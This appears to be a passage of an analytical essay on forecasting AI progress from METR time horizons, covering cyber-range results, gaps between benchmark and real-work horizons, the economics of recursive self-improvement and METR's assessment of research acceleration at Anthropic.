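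GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, and a typical run took about 15 hours. These are the model's running times, not horizons, and AISI's announcement of the result doesn't give a human time for Zero Energy. The 12 successes in 12 runs, all on the same network, are also limited evidence of reliability. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

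The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off, and nobody was defending the network. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no passwords, so the result doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency. He warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation and is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling",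 meaning that it believes the models can do more than it observed.

Going from failing every attempt to succeeding on every attempt at a single range makes progress look more sudden than it probably was, because a modest improvement can get a model past the one step where it always failed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a wider set of challenges involving real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from Sol to Astra, from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. These are large gains for two models released within a few months of each other, but neither model solved any of the hardest group, which Irregular calls "Elite".

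The missed prediction should worry anyone who hopes trends will give advance warning. AISI had its own horizon data and METR's, had tested most of the leading models, and had designed the range itself. If its experts could not foresee the result a few months ahead, an outsider with only METR's chart would be unlikely to have done better.

Even so, the cyber results are some way from showing a decisive capability. A country that could break into many company networks could do a lot of damage, but it might not be able to disable another state's armed forces, whose most important systems may have no connection to the internet. Any lead in cyber capability may also be short-lived. In July 2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

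### Abilities without a horizon

None of these studies measures a horizon for military planning, weapons design, physical production or strategy against an opponent who adapts. For physical work, METR's 2025 comparison included driving and RLBench (a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm), which are very different from running a shipyard or a missile factory. For RLBench, it used the length of demonstrations as the human time.

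In biology, AISI has measured how much AI helps people rather than what it can do alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for one dangerous laboratory task with AI as with the internet alone. This result is important for judging the risk of terrorism, but it doesn't include a task length, so nobody can put it on METR's chart or calculate a doubling time from it.

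A horizon may not make sense for some of these abilities. Nguyen and Fithian suggest asking several questions before trusting a horizon in any field, including whether the tasks represent the real work and whether human time has the same objective meaning from one task to the next. Military planning does badly on both. Nobody can fight a war repeatedly to find out which plans work, so researchers would have to score plans in a simulation or ask officers to grade them. A staff can also spend a week or a year on the same plan, depending on how much time it has.

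Measurement is harder still when a task involves an opponent. A plan's chance of success then depends on who the opponent is and can fall to zero once the opponent has seen the plan, whereas a programming task that takes a person eight hours will be just as hard next year. AISI's results on undefended networks could therefore overstate what the models would achieve against people trying to stop them. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would be a first step towards measuring this.

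### Whether software can stand in for the rest

The software trend plausibly reflects a general ability. The same models do both software and other tasks, and companies improve them mainly by adding computing power and training them better, which should help with many subjects. Doubling times in maths, science, computer use and cyberattack have been close to those in software, even where the time horizons themselves were far apart. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models had improved by similar amounts in nearly all groups of occupations. Much military work also consists of things AI already does, such as reading reports, writing code and calculating. If the trend does reflect a general ability, a planner could apply it to other subjects, adding a delay of perhaps two years for those where AI is weaker.

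The case for uneven progress starts with the large differences between horizons on different tasks. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* argues that these can reach many orders of magnitude, even within computer work. People succeed at about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, typically in under two minutes, while the best AI systems at the time managed a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find facts in texts that would take most people days to read. METR also expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The subjects with similar doubling times are mostly ones where a program can check the answer, unlike war planning, and reinforcement learning works best on such subjects.

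I think the software trend is a decent proxy for cyberattack and a poor one for the rest.

The evidence for cyberattack is direct, since AISI measured nearly the same doubling time there as in software until early 2026. For military planning or physical production, the only evidence is an analogy with subjects that are much easier to test. A decisive capability that needed several of these abilities would not arrive until the slowest of them had developed enough. If that one improved at the pace of Tesla's driving software, a warning based on the METR chart could come years too early.

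Uneven progress across tasks could also delay the chart's warning. Chess, Go and poker are all games of strategy against an opponent, yet computers beat the best people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. METR's 2025 comparison repeats a suggestion that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years, and they surpassed people two decades before GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds on software tasks. Those games have fixed rules and a computer can practise them millions of times, neither of which is true of war. But if some narrower military problem can be simulated as well as chess can, a specialised system might master it without any change in the software trend.

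## Whether benchmark horizons carry over to real work

Suppose a customer complains that an online shop is slow. A programmer at the shop has to find out which page the customer means, ask whether the owner wants a quick repair or a lasting one, remember that another team relies on the same code, and avoid losing any orders while she tests a fix. Her colleagues may still disagree about whether she did it well. If METR turned this job into a benchmark task, it would give the agent one slow program, a target speed and a disposable copy of the data, and another program would check the result.

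Lee expects such complications to become more important. Longer jobs also tend to have more of them. People can correct a spelling mistake without talking to anyone, but few finish a month-long project without a change of plan. The gap between benchmark horizons and real ones could therefore grow as horizons lengthen. If it does, forecasters can't correct for it just by adding a fixed delay.

### Knowing the project

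Kwa and colleagues chose one working month as a milestone partly because new employees often finish settling in and start to be useful around then. They have learned who to ask and which parts of the code are fragile. An agent starts each METR task without this kind of knowledge, as did the people METR timed.

METR used a small set of changes to its own code to measure how much familiarity with a codebase matters. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to make the changes as the code's maintainers did. The agents did about as well as METR's method predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than it predicted from the maintainers' times. So an agent with a one-hour horizon has a roughly 50% chance of completing a job that takes a maintainer only three to 12 minutes.

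### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues also checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks against a list of 16 features that make real work messy. For example, a task is messier if mistakes can't be undone, if each attempt uses up a limited resource, or if it is hard to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Another feature on the list, according to the programming blog emptysqua.re, is that the agent can't tell whether its own actions caused what happened.

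Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. But they improved at a similar pace on both, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is good evidence for a constant gap between the two, at least among tasks that METR could put in its suite. A program could score all of these tasks, so even the messiest lacked much of what makes the shop programmer's job difficult. The models also date from early 2025 or before, when companies had only just begun large-scale reinforcement learning.

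The researchers also read some of the failed runs. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked in 12 of 31 failures, whereas o1 did so in only two of 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, although the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

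### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

In a later study, METR asked whether software maintainers, who review proposed changes before adding them, would accept AI-written code that had passed automated tests. It used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model has to fix reported problems in real open-source software. According to emptysqua.re, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some changes broke unrelated code or didn't really fix the problem, and others ignored the project's conventions.

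The study measures whether an agent's first attempt is good enough. According to the blog, human contributors often have to revise their first attempt too, and the models might have succeeded after some discussion. An agent that could answer a reviewer's comments might therefore do much better.

This result can't be turned into a simple correction to horizons. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, an agent that passed every test would satisfy them only 50% of the time, and an agent that sometimes failed the tests would have no 50% horizon by their standard. Rejections are probably rarer for small changes than for large ones, so the gap between the horizon based on tests and the one based on maintainer approval would depend on task length and could grow as agents take on longer work.

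SWE-bench also provides an example of an error that changed the slope of a trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They think the difference may come from the benchmark's human times, which estimate how long each task would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Compared with the times METR's contractors took, these estimates were too short, mainly for the easiest tasks. This made weak models' horizons too short and exaggerated the growth from weak models to strong ones.

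Some real work is easy to score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR let six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and other costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

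METR estimates that a person needs around 16 hours for each 1%. The two best models therefore did the equivalent of about 16 to 24 hours of human work, broadly in line with benchmark horizons at the time. METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original. Still, the result suggests that benchmark horizons carry over fairly well to real work if success can be measured by timing.

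### What AI companies record about their own work

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents do at work that people actually give them. For its September 2026 post, it used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents as successes or failures. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a human would take. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

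For the November update, OpenAI reported how often agents finished tasks on their own. The table gives the results and rough estimates of the horizons they imply. The estimates come from drawing a logistic curve like METR's through each month's two success rates, counting tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
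| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than on METR's suite. The implied 80% horizon hardly grew, and at that pace would take about 19 months to double. The 80% figure is much less certain because the calculation included no tasks that short. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, more than twice its level in March, while the 50% horizon would barely have changed.

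Agents improved quickly on the longer tasks, which is clear even without fitting a curve. In October they succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long.

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. In the November update, OpenAI reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT adds in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August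 to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

These figures come from real work, but they probably leave out much of the messiest part. OpenAI dropped tasks with uncertain outcomes in September, and people are most likely to dispute the quality of that kind of work. Agents also did very little high-level planning. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that some researchers thought the agents still lacked taste in research and produced poor work that needed close checking. An AI classifier could easily miss such faults, just as SWE-bench's automated tests missed many that the maintainers then found.

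Agents can still be very useful with a modest success rate. Researchers can throw away failed attempts, so these figures are compatible with METR's estimate, which Zvi discusses, that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares company data with what benchmarks would predict. Google DeepMind published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long.

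He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Without this adjustment, the gap would be even wider. He says in an appendix that the adjustment hardly affects his overall conclusions.

The 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests. Suppose that one request in ten is impossible. To reach 80% overall, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others. If its success curve is as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon shrinks to less than a third of its former length, while its 50% horizon shrinks only to about two-thirds. If 15% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks to about a tenth. At 20%, no task is short enough for the agent to reach the target. Small errors in the estimated share of impossible requests can therefore greatly change Naam's factor of 33.

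METR's use of contractors may account for another large part of the gap. OpenAI may have estimated how long its own researchers, who know the code, would take, whereas METR timed people who were new to each task. If so, the difference could be large, since newcomers took five to 18 times as long in METR's small study. That would leave a factor of about two to seven unexplained. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human would take", so it is unclear how much of this correction applies. Naam acknowledges that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold for this reason, but argues that the gaps he found are much larger.

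The benchmark horizons in this comparison are uncertain too. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models at 80% success, so he used a rule of thumb to estimate their horizons from their scores on Epoch's index. If those estimates were twice as long as METR would have measured, the gap at OpenAI would still be large, at 16 times instead of 33.

The researchers at OpenAI and Google didn't choose their requests to be a fair test of agents. People may do the easy parts of a project themselves when explaining them to an agent would take longer, which would leave agents with tasks that are unusually hard for their length. People may also avoid delegating work that they expect an agent to ruin, which would make agents look better than they are. Without a sample of the work that people kept, nobody can tell which tendency is stronger.

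A change in the mix of tasks matters more for the trend. In September, OpenAI wrote that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, which could hide some of the models' improvement. But researchers were also asking for much more technical help and monitoring, which agents do best. Suppose agents did only two tasks, monitoring training runs with 79% success and writing code to run finished models with 25% success. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the work, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents got no better at either task. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the measured gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

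Naam's claim that the gap is growing could be too strong or too weak, depending on which change was larger. His estimate of OpenAI's slow growth from June to October uses figures for several task lengths, so it is probably steadier than one based on two groups of long tasks. But Google's chart has no earlier period for comparison, so it can't confirm his estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian's work makes the slow growth at OpenAI more puzzling. They found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI, and both of Naam's horizons fall in that range. If the same were true of OpenAI's tasks, even a slightly better agent should have had a much longer 80% horizon. The horizon grew slowly instead, which suggests that many failures on short tasks have little to do with length. Unclear instructions and broken tools could cause such failures, and a more capable agent might still be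 unable to avoid them.

OpenAI agrees that there is a gap. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret this.

### Tasks that need judgement

In their November 2026 update, which also introduced TH2, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested models on work that no program can score. In one task, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research, such as deciding what is worth measuring and whether an argument is good.

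According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But the best designs had improved, with METR rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design could evidently clear that bar without being one METR's staff would want to use.

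These grades can't show whether models' judgement is improving as fast as their coding, because the gap between one grade and the next has no fixed size and so no doubling time can be calculated. Grading also takes skilled staff time, which limits how many designs METR can test. Other researchers might have graded the same designs differently. Evaluation design and philosophy are also a narrow sample of the judgements people make at work. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a sceptic about rapid change, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work.

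### A constant gap or a growing one

The evidence favours a roughly constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons at 50% success on work with a clear outcome. Agents improved at similar rates on METR's messier and tidier tasks, and the implied 50% horizon at OpenAI has grown almost as fast as the horizon on METR's suite. In autumn 2026, the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks and a little over two hours in the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures. The first is about 18 times the second, and the difference METR found between contractors and maintainers could by itself explain that gap. If horizons double every 3.6 months, real work would be about 15 months behind the benchmark.

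At 80% reliability the gap seems to be growing, although the evidence is thin. If agents keep failing at short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, their 80% horizon could stay under half an hour while their 50% horizon reaches days. This would matter much more for an operation that has to work the first time than for research, where people can check results and try again.

Judgement may also fall further behind, because the reinforcement learning that has lengthened benchmark horizons works best when results can be checked automatically. It may do much less to help models choose a research direction or notice that a plan is bad. Opus 5.5's better grade shows some progress at such work, but one improved grade in a year is too little to tell whether models' judgement is improving as fast as their benchmark results.

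Forecasters could use METR's chart for research work that people can check by adding a year or more to its dates. They have no comparable correction for work that depends on reliability or judgement. If a decisive capability needs either, a forecast based on the benchmark trend could be years too early.

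## How longer tasks could lead to a capability jump through AI research

People who expect a sudden jump in AI capability mostly expect AI research to cause it. Much of that research is writing code and running experiments, and people can check the results. Benchmark horizons best predict real performance on this kind of work. A one-month horizon would therefore matter even if it didn't predict how well agents plan wars, because agents with that horizon could do much of the work of building their successors.

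The argument runs in a loop:

1. Longer horizons let agents do more of an AI company's research.
2. The research speeds up.
3. The company's models improve faster.
4. The better models have longer horizons, so agents can take on still more of the research.

### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's staff used to write all their code themselves. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, they began copying short snippets from chatbots in 2023, and agents have more recently begun to write and edit entire files. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as they did from 2021 to 2024.

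In a note on the eightfold increase in code, Kwa (2026) argues from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. As a simplified example of the reasoning, suppose that coding makes up a third of research, in the sense that 1% more code yields a third of a percent more research. Eight times as much code then yields only twice as much research, since two is the cube root of eight. Kwa assumes that code is no worse or wordier than it was before 2025, which is doubtful if agents write long-winded code. He says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

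A company whose researchers are twice as productive won't necessarily improve its models twice as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and having more ideas doesn't give them more of it. They also tend to try the most promising ideas first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. The robot may save a lot of work on its first day but hardly any a week later, when the low branches are bare. For the gains to continue, each new model has to find improvements that the previous one couldn't.

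### When the loop sustains itself

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which better models speed up model-building. Others reserve the term for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops its successors without human help. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham explain in a July 2026 note for METR that they avoided using the term technically in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven other economists. They instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

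A simple equation shows what this would take. Let A stand for AI capability and X for the inputs that companies buy, such as chips, staff and data, in units chosen so that doubling X doubles the pace of progress:

growth rate of A = k × X × A^(f − d)

Here k is a constant and f is the strength of the feedback. Each time capability doubles, AI's help with research multiplies the pace of progress by 2^f. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^d.

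If f is greater than d, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that each doubling of capability makes the next one faster even if the company buys no more chips. If f is smaller than d, progress slows down unless the company keeps buying more chips. Suppose d is 0.4, so that harder problems cut the pace by 24% with every doubling. If f is 0.5, AI's help raises the pace by 41%, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If f is 0.3, AI's help raises the pace by only 23%, and each doubling takes about 7% longer.

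Weaker feedback can still speed up progress a great deal while inputs are growing, as they have been. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If inputs grow exponentially and f is smaller than d, progress settles at the pace where the growth in inputs exactly offsets the net drag:

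growth rate of A = growth rate of X ÷ (d − f)

Without any feedback, this is the growth rate of X divided by d. If f is half of d, the divisor is half as large and progress is twice as fast. So AI can double the pace of progress with half the feedback that self-sustaining acceleration requires, triple it with two-thirds, and increase it tenfold with nine-tenths.

Nobody has measured f well. Whitfill and Cunningham consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their paper. They suggest that an acceleration might fizzle out if companies run short of data, or of computing power for training models, running agents or testing ideas. It might also fizzle out if models improve mainly at research or at designing algorithms rather than in general. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule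 out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

Task horizons affect the equation only through f. If an agent can do only one-hour tasks, people still have to plan the work, divide it up and put the pieces together, so their time limits how fast the research can go. An agent that can run a whole project makes the research less dependent on their time. But nobody knows how f changes as horizons lengthen, so forecasters usually assume a threshold.

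### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has a model called the AI Futures Model that extends the horizon trend until agents could do all of a company's programming, then simulates how much faster the research would go. Kwa has built a simpler model on the same basis, with only eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, his February 2026 version predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

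Estimates of the threshold are mostly guesswork, because no AI company has yet managed without human programmers. It could be one working month or the several years that a large project takes. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold from a horizon of 40 hours, roughly where the best public models were in September 2026.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
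|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one working month) | about 7 months | about 14 months |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | about 20 months | about 40 months |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | about 26 months | about 51 months |

At the recent pace, agents would reach the lowest threshold in spring 2027 and the highest in late 2028. At the slower pace, the two dates would be more than three years apart. Even a forecaster who knew the exact doubling time couldn't say whether the jump was months or years away.

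A bend in the chart could also mislead someone who uses a fixed threshold. Cotra suggested that METR's chart might curve upwards because very long tasks are easy to divide into shorter ones. Agents would then reach a 2,000-hour horizon sooner than the table shows, but they would be no better at research on that date than without the bend. A forecaster who expects the chart to bend for this reason should raise the threshold too. This doesn't apply to a bend caused by faster research, because the agents would then improve sooner.

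There is already some evidence against one proposed threshold. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons would reach about six months in early 2028, and that this would probably be enough for AI companies to roughly double the speed of their internal research. METR concluded that Anthropic was already improving its models about that fast in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. Six working months is about 1,000 hours, or 25 times a 40-hour week. At the recent pace, horizons would take almost 17 months to grow that much. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons than any public one, but even a 160-hour horizon would have been less than a sixth of the proposed threshold.

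METR (2026) had noticed a similar problem in Anthropic's February risk report. Its May 2026 review criticised the report's overall argument for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Forecasts of full automation don't estimate when that speed-up would happen, and they vary widely. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data on AI's role in its research. He expects Claude to lead that research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year, about five years before Kwa's date.

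### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on whether the loop has started. METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mainly for analysing data.

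The investigators held about 15 interviews and saw a wide range of internal records. Zvi's account lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models, staff numbers, computing power and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

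METR's main measure of progress was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
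| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the one in the system card because METR could include new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

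The range across methods is more worrying than the confidence interval, because at 1.1 times there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic. Overall, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

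If the pace has doubled and stays there, the simple equation gives an f of about half of d. This assumes that feedback was negligible before and that the index rises by the same amount with each doubling of capability. If the pace is 1.3 times as fast as before, f is less than a quarter of d, and if it is three times as fast, f is two-thirds of d. None of these values is high enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But they all assume that the pace has settled, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. If f is still rising as agents become more capable, a doubled pace in October 2026 could be an early stage of much faster progress.

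METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is more a judgement than a measurement. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the estimate implies that AI's added help accounts for about 40% of the company's current progress. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Interviewees said that the help came mainly from agents assisting researchers and much less from agents doing research on their own, although METR saw some signs that autonomous research would soon become more important.

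Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if the employees were right, bottlenecks must have kept most of their extra productivity from improving the models.

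METR looked for such bottlenecks and found no sign of a major one in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or the computing power for training and experiments. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't examine the reasoning.

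Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi takes this to mean that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

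That judgement deserves some weight partly because METR's staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising. They had expected diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power to hold progress back, but most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the data. They also said the acceleration could be smaller than they thought, because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. They said it could also be larger, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

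On the same day, METR published a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2", but in the private version it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

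### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded to the assessment the day it came out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's view that the pace could increase further by default.

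McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable if the acceleration comes from methods that others could copy. It also suits a company with competitors. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish in the following weeks its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

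### AI or money

Imas and Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. In the equation, doubling the growth rate of X has the same effect on the pace of progress as halving d − f. The index alone therefore can't show whether progress sped up because of more spending or better AI assistance.

METR's data rule out one version of their explanation, since the computing power Anthropic used for training had not grown faster than before. But companies also buy other inputs, including the labour of AI agents. Willison (2026) discusses a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 worth in late August. He guesses that the steep rise at the end came when employees got access to GPT-6 Astra. Such spending fits both explanations, since the company is buying more of an input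 because AI has become useful for research.

Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that its index, METR's horizons and a set of maths benchmarks had all accelerated since 2023. A separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, best described all three. These models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new way of training can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured. METR's investigators doubted that a single breakthrough could have sustained the acceleration at Anthropic for a year, but much of the evidence for their view is hidden too.

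The two explanations have similar consequences as long as f is below d. Feedback then multiplies the effect of spending but can't replace it, so progress would slow down in either case once companies could no longer increase their spending. The difference becomes crucial if f rises above d, because progress would then keep accelerating on a flat budget. A planner worried about a sudden jump would learn most from a period when a company's spending stopped growing, because if its models then kept improving faster and faster, increased spending could not be the reason.

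### Measuring research in money

Task horizons measure only indirectly how much agents contribute to research. A benchmark task ends when the agent passes, but researchers can nearly always improve a result by working on it longer. The horizon also leaves out what the agent costs. Ord points out that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their horizons, the agents become less competitive with people over time, and part of the trend reflects only higher spending on computing.

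So far this doesn't seem to have happened on benchmark tasks. Redwood Research calculates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. At that rate, a 40-hour task that would cost $6,000 for a person paid $150 an hour would cost $180 for an agent.

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which AI agents and people achieve the same amount. Agents work quickly and cheaply, so they tend to do better on a small budget, while people make better use of a large one. In a July survey of such measures for METR (2026), Cunningham explains that human time is a natural way to count human effort, but that money makes more sense for comparing people and agents.

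This is closer to the evidence the feedback argument depends on. If a company can get the same improvement from an agent for a tenth of what a person would cost, it can do ten times as much of that kind of research on the same budget. If the agent costs more than a person, the company gains only where it is short of people or in a hurry. A high success rate on benchmark tasks can't show whether the agent costs less than a person.

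METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder reports that METR valued the human work behind each 1% gain in speed at about $2,500, assuming $150 an hour. Claude Opus 4.8's gain of about 1.5% was therefore worth less than $4,000 of human work. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000, so human work would have been cheaper unless the agent spent well under half of that.

The contrast with Redwood's 3% suggests that agents have a much smaller cost advantage in open-ended research than on benchmark tasks. The contestants told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent's failed ideas also cost money, and after 78 records few easy ideas were left.

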